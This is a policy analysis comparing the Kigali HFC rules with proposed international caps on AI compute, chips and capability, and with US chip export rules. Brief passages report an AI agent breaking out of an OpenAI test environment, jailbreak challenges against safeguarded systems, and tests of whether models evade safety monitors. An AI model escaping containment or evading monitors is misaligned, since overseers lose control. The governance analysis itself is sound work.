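The conversion to H100-equivalents is also less settled than a gas's global warming potential (GWP). A new chip may be twice as fast as an H100 at one kind of arithmetic and four times as fast at another, so negotiators would have to choose which to count.

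A treaty that copied the HFC formula would count a country's chip production plus imports minus exports each year. It would ignore chips already installed, as the Kigali rules ignore gas already inside equipment. This would work badly because a chip can run for years, whereas a tonne of refrigerant can leak only once. A country with 100,000 H100-equivalents that added 20,000 a year would have 200,000 after five years if none wore out, although its annual "consumption" had not increased. A chip limit should therefore apply to the number installed.

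### OpenAI's case for a capability limit

A capability limit can be set without guessing how much compute a dangerous model needs. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they would relax these limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

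Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In September an AI agent broke out of one of OpenAI's test environments. According to Constantin, they say that OpenAI responded by pausing work on its strongest models and that the pause set it back against competitors.

Their preferred measure is perplexity. To calculate it, a developer gives a model text it hasn't seen and records how much probability the model assigns to each next token (a word or piece of a word). A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one-half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, which is worse. Developers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

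Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made the scientific case a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that a model gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large amount of data, and that other methods mainly harness that intelligence. Perplexity also falls when developers find better algorithms, so a perplexity limit would cover progress that a compute limit misses.

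Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would define that milestone in advance, for example as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

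The proposal lacks much of the detail a treaty rule would need. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### Anthropic's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's data and published the equivalent curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

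Loss measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, so it doesn't reflect the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model is trained on tasks such as coding and rewarded for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

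| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable.

Kaplan also thinks that developers could game the measure by changing their training to give a worse loss without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives such text zero probability. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in training.

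His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings for its models, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

The timing objection has the best evidence, because the loss figures in the table come from OpenAI. Pachocki had already acknowledged the problem and proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less than it may seem. The claim that reinforcement learning is riskier is harder to judge without the details of the incidents.

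Both companies have commercial interests in the choice. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.75. Both have a total loss of 225, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second appears much closer to a limit. A treaty could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and using the same text for every company. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared set of texts.

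### Capability after training

Kaplan would measure capability after all training is complete, test whether models can evade safety monitors, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are more directly related to the harm than pretraining loss is, but they are also more complicated, because negotiators would have to decide what happens when a model exceeds one limit but not another.

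An ordinary test would not work as a permanent unit of AI capability. On MMLU, a 2020 test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025, according to Understanding AI. Models can't score much above 93 per cent without cheating, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. A limit at 95 per cent would therefore not restrict any model, however capable. An index can add harder tests over time, but someone would have to ensure that a score of 150 meant the same in 2030 as in 2026.

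Test scores can't usefully be added up, since two models that each score 127 aren't equivalent to one that scores 254. A limit based on scores would also give companies, which now want their models to do well on tests, a reason to make them do badly.

Checking a score requires access to the model, including versions that the company never releases. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had deep access to Anthropic when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to embed outside evaluators with access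 similar to that of its own risk teams. A treaty would need every company to accept a similar arrangement and rival governments to trust the evaluators.

Capability limits might also need frequent revision. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures from testing 13 models on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Models would take 11 months to cross Pachocki's range from 0.70 to 0.68 at the earlier rate, but less than seven weeks at the later one. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the way OpenAI measures loss could explain the shape of the curve. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI has little test data.

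Larsen and colleagues would still adopt a perplexity limit, with a reasonable third party judging compliance. They think it would slow progress somewhat and give companies a standard to improve. They don't expect it to last on its own, because reinforcement learning alone might turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

### Why a fixed compute limit gets looser

A tonne of HFC-134a that leaks in 2045 will count the same as one that leaked in 2019, but the same amount of compute yields more capability each year because developers learn to train equally good models with fewer operations.

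Using models from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year.

Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year and a treaty cuts its compute limit by 40 per cent after five years. Developers may then use 0.6 times the original compute, but each operation achieves as much as 3⁵, or 243, operations did at the start. They can therefore train a model that would at first have needed about 146 times the original limit. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of improvement.

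| Time for the compute needed to halve | Efficiency gain per year | What the reduced limit allows after five years, in original limits |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 12 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 109 |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 146 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 2,458 |

Even at the slowest rate, the treaty would allow much more capable models after the cut than before it. If gains were threefold each year, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds annually to keep capability constant. The threshold for the ban in Scher and colleagues' treaty would have to drop from 10²⁴ to below 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and the ban would then cover training runs that the treaty would now leave unmonitored. Officials regulating HFCs would face a similar problem if the GWP of HFC-134a rose from 1,430 to about 347,000 in five years.

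The estimate by Ho and colleagues may be too low for 2026. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and thinks it could speed up as AI does more of the research. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss is consistent with this, though larger training runs could also have contributed. Epoch AI, a research group, separates the effects of better algorithms and larger training runs by combining its capability index with data on training compute, which companies rarely disclose.

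The falling cost of using AI shouldn't replace the threefold figure in the calculation, because the cost of answering test questions doesn't show how many operations a developer needs for training. Cheaper chips may also be part of the reason a new model reaches the same test score for less money than last year's.

Efficiency might improve more slowly under a strict cap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, one method multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by four at 10²⁵ FLOP. If a treaty kept training runs small, developers would gain less from such methods, and the limit would loosen more slowly than in the table.

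Scher and colleagues don't rely on this. They would also ban some research into better algorithms, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre. Larsen and colleagues see a similar need with a perplexity limit, because companies could still accumulate improvements they weren't allowed to use. A company that later broke the limit could then advance very quickly, and thieves could pass the unused methods to other developers.

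### When a country needs a baseline

A cap on each training run needs no national baseline. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would set the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run for developers in Kenya and California, so no committee would have to examine old invoices to work out each country's starting level.

Past use would still matter. People could keep using existing AI, so a company that had trained a large model before the ban could go on selling access to it. A newcomer couldn't train an equally good model until better algorithms brought the necessary compute below the limit.

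A cap on each country's chips or total compute would need a starting level, but the data for calculating one are poor. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the shares may have changed a good deal since.

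The table uses those shares to illustrate three ways of dividing 100 units of compute among countries. The middle column allocates 70 units according to past use and 30 according to population.

| | Past use | Past use plus an allowance | Equal shares per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 54 | 4 |
| China | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| All other countries | 10 | 31 | 79 |

Allowances based on past use would be easiest for the United States to accept, because it would not have to give up chips at the start, but they would also make its lead permanent. Equal shares are the simplest to defend as fair, but the United States would have to shut down about 95 per cent of its capacity, while many other countries would receive allowances far larger than they could use. It is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to such a cut, and Scher and colleagues consider American and Chinese participation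 essential.

An allowance for latecomers is a compromise, as it was in the HFC rules. Governments could base the HFC allowance on something they had already measured, the HCFCs that countries still had to replace, but AI chips have no such predecessor. Negotiators could use population, the size of the economy or planned data centres, though using planned data centres would encourage governments to announce projects they didn't intend to build.

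Negotiators would also have to decide which country's allowance covers an American company's data centre in the Gulf. Under the HFC rules, its chips would count towards the allowance of the country that imported them. The United States might prefer this because it would leave more of its allowance for chips at home, while the host country might object to using its allowance on a foreign company.

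### Choosing the baseline years

If a limit's baseline is set from future years, countries have an incentive to use more in those years. The HFC rules for developing countries had this weakness, and it would be much worse for AI.

Suppose governments announce that each country's baseline will be its use four years later. If HFC use grows by 10 to 15 per cent a year, the baseline will be about 1.5 to 1.75 times the level at the announcement. If compute doubles every year, the baseline will be 16 times the level at the announcement.

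Differences in growth rates between countries could be just as important. If two countries each have 100 units of compute, and one doubles its total every year while the other grows by 15 per cent a year, they will have 1,600 and 175 units four years later, in the baseline year. Any later limit set as the same percentage of each country's baseline would allow the first country about nine times as much as the second. A government that expected a treaty would therefore have a strong reason to build data centres as fast as it could, so negotiations could speed up the growth they were meant to limit.

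A baseline set from past years removes that incentive but makes the first limit very strict. If compute doubles every year, a freeze at the level of three years ago requires an 87.5 per cent cut. For HFCs growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, the same rule would require a cut of 25 to 34 per cent.

Averaging has a similar effect. If a country used 100, 200 and 400 units in three consecutive years, its average is 233. A freeze at that average would require a 42 per cent cut from the latest year's level. With 10 per cent annual growth, as in the HFC case, the cut would be 9 per cent.

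The least bad baseline is probably a single recent date, before governments announced that they were negotiating baselines. A past date would prevent countries from raising their starting level, and a recent one would keep the first limit close to current use. Chips would be the easiest unit to reconstruct for that date, from sales and delivery records. Total training compute would be much harder, because negotiators would need companies' private records of past training runs, and a country would get a larger allowance if its companies overstated the compute they had used.

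## Timetables, country groups and exemptions for AI limits

The Kigali Amendment fixes HFC limits decades ahead. Companies can plan for those dates because they have substitutes for most uses and know roughly how long it takes to convert a factory. Under most proposals for limiting AI, governments would instead impose a cap or a pause at once and relax it when they had evidence that more capable AI was safe.

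### Dates or conditions

Nobody knows when researchers will be able to control AI that is much smarter than people, so any date for relaxing a limit would be a guess. Scher and colleagues instead suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions in their treaty. Governments might first want alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, to have had years of success and to agree that their methods work. Governments might also require strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Meeting these conditions could take decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

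Existing treaties are little help in writing such conditions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, including the Montreal Protocol. None has specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose, but most have rules for a country that wants to leave early. Under START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, either country could leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

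Finke then compares seven ways to decide when to relax a cap on training compute. A condition is accurate if governments can meet it only when the danger has fallen, and verifiable if there is no doubt about whether they have met it. Finke also grades how much freedom each option leaves a country to change its mind, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy as the most important criterion and precedent as the least important, and the table omits precedent.

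| When governments relax the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low |
| On a fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| When a country withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| After a period without AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| Once a global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| After enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
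| On conditions that the parties write later | Not graded | Not graded | High |

The grade for incidents seems too high. A period without incidents under a cap is weak evidence about the stronger models that would follow, as Finke acknowledges, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose.

Progress in safety gets the best grade for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. In an experiment Finke cites, people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system with safeguards, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the researchers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had relaxed its cap after the first result would have acted too soon.

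Because of such difficulties, Finke recommends writing the conditions later. The cap would start immediately, and a new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

The idea comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer and left restrictions to a later treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Finke puts the restrictions first and the research into when to relax them second, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

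If extending the agreement requires every party's consent, one government that wants to resume training large models can end the agreement by refusing both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests letting a subset of the parties decide. Under the Kigali rules, by contrast, the last limit continues indefinitely unless the parties change it. An AI cap on those terms would be safer, but a government that opposed all further development could block every proposed condition, and some countries might refuse to sign without an expiry date.

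Companies could also prepare for a known expiry date. If they expected the cap to end in year five, they could buy chips and build data centres in year four, much as HFC traders can stockpile gas before a limit tightens.

### Falling, fixed and rising caps

Better algorithms let developers train better models with the same compute, so the effect of a compute cap over time depends on whether it falls, stays fixed or rises. The table applies the threefold yearly improvement from the earlier example to a cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP per training run. The last column shows how much compute a developer would have needed at the start to train a model as good as the cap later allows, as a multiple of the original cap.

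| Type of cap | Cap after five years | What it allows, in original caps |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by two-thirds each year | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1 |
| Stays fixed | 10²⁴ FLOP | 243 |
| Rises tenfold after a safety review | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,430 |

A fixed cap therefore allows stronger models over time, whether or not anybody has shown that they are safe. If governments want capability to depend on evidence, they have to lower the cap by default and hold it steady or raise it only when the evidence is good enough. The alternative is to keep the cap fixed and adopt the research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose.

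Negotiators could use Kigali's published percentages for a falling cap on AI, but they would need shorter steps. Most HFC limits last about five years. A five-year step would let AI capability grow 243-fold before the next cut, so each step would have to last a year or less. A fixed cap resembles the HFC freeze, and the parties would have to revise it often.

A cap that rises with evidence would depend most on expert review. The Kigali parties divide this work sensibly, with the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel supplying the technical findings and governments making the decision. But they made the possible delay for Group 2 depend on a growth threshold that they never set. An AI agreement would repeat this mistake if it allowed its cap to be relaxed after "sufficient" progress in safety without defining "sufficient".

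Dates are still useful for steps that governments control. A treaty could set deadlines for registering chips, admitting inspectors and holding the first safety review. Only increases in the cap would depend on meeting conditions.

### Changing a limit by vote

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, which lets the parties change an HFC limit by a binding vote, is much faster than amending a treaty but may still be slow for AI. A proposal needs six months' notice before the annual meeting, and it normally takes another six months for the change to take effect, so an adjustment takes at least a year. A proposal that just misses the deadline for one meeting takes about two years. Threefold yearly gains would loosen a fixed cap by a factor of three in one year and nine in two. The parties could shorten the process by calling an extraordinary meeting and choosing an earlier start date.

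Countries may also refuse to let others outvote them on a matter of national security. The HFC procedure requires a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing countries, which protects each group but no single country. If an AI agreement similarly required a majority of the five countries with the most computing power, three of them could outvote the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues would avoid this by giving control of the agreement to an Executive Council that at first contains only the United States and China. They argue that a small number of decision-makers can change the rules quickly. But if each government has a veto, the default applies whenever they disagree. A fixed cap favours the government that wants looser limits, because it can block every change and wait for better algorithms, while a cap that falls automatically favours the government that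 wants tighter limits.

A formula that adjusts limits automatically would reduce the number of votes. The United States included one in the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 export regulation that controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most powerful closed models. According to *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025), the threshold for control would have risen as openly available models improved. A treaty could instead use a formula to lower a compute cap, though the parties would first have to agree on how to measure progress in algorithms.

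A country that loses a vote can also leave. Finke would let a country withdraw over extraordinary events at four months' notice, because the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months. Members would then have time to respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly got enough chips to compete. But if an adjustment took six months to start, an outvoted member could leave before it took effect. Whether losing a vote counts as an extraordinary event would be debatable, and Finke notes that governments still dispute North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

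No country has ever left the Montreal Protocol, but security treaties have been less stable. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Russia suspended its participation in New START, the successor to START, before the treaty expired. Both countries did this even though the treaties' limits could not be changed without their agreement. Letting a majority change the limits over a member's objection would therefore probably make an AI agreement harder to hold together.

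### Why a later deadline is dangerous

The Kigali parties gave developing countries more time to cut HFCs, and gave ten of them even longer. If India uses more HFCs while Germany cuts its use, the climate benefits less, but Germany's cuts still help. Under an AI agreement, letting some countries start later could cancel the benefit of the other countries' restraint, because one country may be able to build the dangerous system alone.

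Finke estimates that China's models are about seven months behind American ones on average. Suppose American developers stopped advancing today and Chinese developers had four more years, the gap between the HFC freezes for Group 1 and Group 2. At their present pace, Chinese developers would catch up after seven months and be 41 months ahead when their own limit began.

Progress might slow once they took the lead, because a developer at the frontier has nobody to copy. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, explains that a capability tends to become cheaper to reproduce after somebody has demonstrated it. This effect could shrink the 41-month lead, but it also makes catching up cheaper for countries further behind.

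The risk extends beyond China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped at the same time and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A three-year grace period for all other countries would give that developer enough time to do so.

Most countries wouldn't need a grace period. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power, so few other countries have developers that could exceed a cap on large training runs. A later deadline would do little to help Kenya, which has no such runs to stop, and would most help a country close to the frontier, which is the reverse of what a designer of the limits would want.

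Poorer countries could still get help, or more time to set up chip registers, as long as the cap applied to them from the start. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly advised the United States to keep export limits on countries that could overtake it, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, while letting other buyers get small quantities of chips easily.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

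The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office. It put countries into three tiers and set different limits on how many advanced AI chips each could import. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 countries in the capped group.

| Tier | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom | Essentially unrestricted |
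| 2 | India, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland | A cap for each country |
| 3 | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | Effectively none |

The cap for a tier 2 country was 790 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of a chip's computing power, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s, and it had to last from 2025 to the end of 2027. A country that used up its allowance in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*.

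A buyer could import up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence, and these did not count towards the country's cap. A government could double its country's cap by making an agreement with the United States. A tier 2 company that met strict security rules could have its own allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, more than six times the cap for its whole country. American cloud companies with a general authorisation had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 per cent in any one tier 2 country.

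The Diffusion Rule grouped countries very differently from Kigali, where developed countries agreed to start their cuts first. The United States, which had the most computing power, set no cap for itself and tried to keep tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the frontier.

CSIS argues that the caps would have shrunk as chips improved, because an allowance of 50,000 H100s covers only about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200 chips or 13,000 of its GB300s. But those fewer chips can do the same amount of arithmetic, so the country would not lose computing power. It would fall behind countries without caps, though better algorithms would let it train stronger models on the same allowance. Over time, the cap would therefore have done more to preserve America's lead and less to prevent dangerous capabilities.

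The United States also gave buyers little certainty about later years. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, described the rule as a three-year roadmap in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It gave no allocations beyond those three years because security needs and the industry were changing.

### Criticism and replacement

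Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, warning that capped countries would buy from China instead. Winter-Levy reports that Biden's officials found no evidence that China could export many AI chips, since it could not meet its own demand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported the rule's approach.

The diplomatic objection was harder to answer. Poland and the Baltic states, all close NATO allies, were in the same tier as Yemen. Malaysia had perhaps the most to lose. CSIS cites a forecast that Malaysia's data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. CSIS also doubted the defence that the caps affected only a few countries with serious AI ambitions. Governments could still resent being forbidden to try to reach the frontier, even if they would never have reached it.

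The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded to "second-tier status". The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress.

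The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made the repeal formal on 19 November 2026. The new rule has no national caps, but exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

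Exporters also need a licence for chips going to any data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm summary *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of processing performance, roughly 760 H100s. The threshold applies to the combined total for linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting its work between them.

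The United States has tried a relative limit on direct chip sales to China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows licensed shipments of a given chip to China and Macau of up to half the number that the manufacturer ships to US customers. Such a limit helps preserve an American lead, but it does not hold down the total because it rises with American demand.

Officials never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so nobody knows whether its caps would have slowed AI development or sent buyers to China. Its quick end mainly shows how easily a government can abandon limits its predecessor imposed. Countries might have had more reason to defend the rule if they had negotiated their own places on its list, as India and the Gulf states did at Kigali.

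### An exemption for medical or safety research

Any strict AI cap would bring requests for exemptions, and the case for exempting medicine and safety research would be strong. The Kigali exemption for hot countries looks like a careful model. It uses an objective temperature test, covers a short list of equipment, runs in four-year terms and is reviewed by experts. A country that uses it loses funding for the exempt gas.

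The objective test is difficult to copy. Officials could define a medical project by its training data and exempt, for example, a model trained only on protein structures or X-ray images. Such a model can't write software. But a model that answers doctors' questions needs to learn from a great deal of ordinary text, so a developer who trained one above the cap would also have made a powerful general model.

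Even a narrow list of exemptions would be open to misuse, because the same chips can serve any use. A technician can misuse a cylinder of exempt gas only once, but a data centre can change what its chips are doing every hour. At the speed in the earlier example, a hospital group with 1,000 exempt H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under ten months by diverting them for a tenth of the time.

The November 2026 export rule has an exemption of this kind. Data centres don't need the new remote-access licence for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see online, because the bureau considers them less of a security threat. Morrison Foerster notes that the licence requirement can apply later if a data centre changes how it uses the chips. The law therefore covers diversion to other uses, but officials still have to detect it.

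Scher and colleagues would permit specialised AI, such as self-driving cars, and have inspectors check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. These checks give more protection than a promise about a project's purpose, but inspectors need access to the code and data, which a hospital or drug company may want to keep private.

The four-year term would be far too long for AI. If efficiency tripled each year, a fixed amount of compute could do 81 times as much by the end of the term. The Montreal Protocol's older essential-use exemption is a better model because it requires yearly requests for specific quantities. An AI version could cover one training run at a time and expire when the run ended.

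Loss of funding would not deter a company from seeking an exemption if it expected to earn billions from a stronger model. Exempted developers should instead face closer inspection. This would discourage developers who wanted to hide something, and an honest research group might accept it.

Safety research is the hardest case for exemptions. The conditions for relaxing a cap depend on this research, and some researchers may need to study very capable models. But a model that is too dangerous for a company to train is still dangerous when a safety institute trains it. The institute could often use existing models, and a treaty could require it to show why they were inadequate before its request for an exemption is considered.

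### Does AI have a substitute?

Critics of the comparison point out that HFC users could switch to another coolant. In an online discussion that Dlal started on the Montreal Protocol's anniversary in 2024, one commenter said the protocol dealt with an exceptionally easy problem, with few factories and simple substitutes, and was a poor guide to AI. Another replied that AI development was also concentrated in a handful of companies. That concentration makes a limit easier to enforce, but it doesn't give AI users a substitute.

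Existing AI may partly substitute for the more capable models that a cap would rule out. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using today's models and would allow new ones for narrow tasks. Somebody who wants help with a letter doesn't need a more capable model next year, and a car company needs a system that drives well, which doesn't require the ability to design a virus. A cap might be a fairly small burden on such users.

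An older AI model won't satisfy those who want to be ahead of everyone else. A refrigerator owner wants cold food and doesn't care which gas provides it, but a government that fears a rival's AI wants something better than the rival has. A verified limit on both countries would reduce the need for a better model. A stronger model might also help cure diseases that today's AI can't, so delay would do harm on a scale that no coolant user faced.

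Substitutes will therefore differ by use, as they did for HFCs. For each exemption request, a technical panel could check whether an existing or specialised system would be enough.

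## Chip licences and trade with countries outside an AI agreement

An AI cap that applies to every country from the start still needs a way to keep chips from people who would break it. Kigali's import and export licences and its ban on trade with non-parties could help. Chips are in some ways easier to license than the gases Kigali controls. But a trade ban would probably work best on countries that pose little danger themselves.

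### What officials could license

Advanced chips suit licensing because they are physical goods, they are expensive (an H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025), and a manufacturer can give each one its own serial number. Chip-making machines suit it even better, because there are fewer of them and each can make chips for years.

Cloud access is harder to license. A company can rent chips in another country over the internet, so nothing passes through customs and the only records belong to the data centre. A government can still license the sale of chips to the data centre, on condition that the operator checks who its customers are.

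Model files are the hardest of all. The United States added a control on some closed models' weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but dropped it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security.)

### A handful of suppliers

Scher and colleagues describe the supply chain for AI chips as it stood in 2025.

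| Step | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Designing the chips | Nvidia, for the vast majority |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC in Taiwan, with about 90 per cent of the market |
| Making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | Two or three companies |
| Building extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands, the only supplier |

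In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make all the processors for AI chips. A few countries also dominate HFC production, but they have many more plants. China, the United States and the EU alone have 37 chemical plants that report HFC-23 emissions. Inspectors at the three chip factories would see most new AI chips leave. The main gap would be China, where an emerging domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips.

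Far more money is at stake in chips, though. Scher contrasts a CFC market of about $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because a company's value includes many years of expected profits. Scher estimates that the AI industry is roughly 30 times as large as the CFC market was.

### Licensing chips on the Kigali pattern

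The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains most of what a chip licensing system would need. The table compares its rules with those for HFCs.

| HFC rule | Chip rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Governments report yearly totals | Within 120 days, governments register every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, with its location and any serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days |
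| Importers and exporters need a licence, in some countries for each shipment | Governments give 14 days' notice of every transfer, even inside one country, and wait for approval |
| The Ozone Secretariat compares exporters' and importers' reports afterwards | Sender and receiver agree the route and receipt with the treaty's technical body, and inspectors may watch |
| Producers subtract gas they have destroyed | A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction |

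The draft's rules are stricter mainly because chips can do damage so quickly. Suppose a factory's records show 10,000 H100s going to a country that recorded only 6,000 arriving. Officials tracking HFCs would compare such figures the following year. At the speed in the earlier examples, the 4,000 missing chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's cap on a training run, in about a week, and could do so twelve times in the 90 days between register updates.

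Serial numbers would make the comparison more useful for chips than it is for gas. Officials could list the missing chips and recognise one that later turned up in a repair shop, whereas they can't identify a particular kilogram of HFC-134a.

Matching the two governments' records would not catch a chip that arrived as declared and was later smuggled out, because the records would agree. An annual declaration could help. If the world had 10 million registered chips in January, factories made 3 million during the year and inspectors certified the destruction of 500,000, the registers should add up to 12.5 million in December. If they add up to 12.3 million, 200,000 chips are missing.

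A chip register has to be much more accurate than any system the Ozone Secretariat has run. An error of 1.6 per cent would hardly matter for HFCs, but 200,000 H100s missing from the register could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours.

### American chip licences in late 2026

The closest existing system is American export licensing, which has been both loosened and tightened this year. In January the government replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China and Macau, according to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Among other conditions in the Federal Register, the exports must not divert factory capacity from American customers, and the Chinese recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

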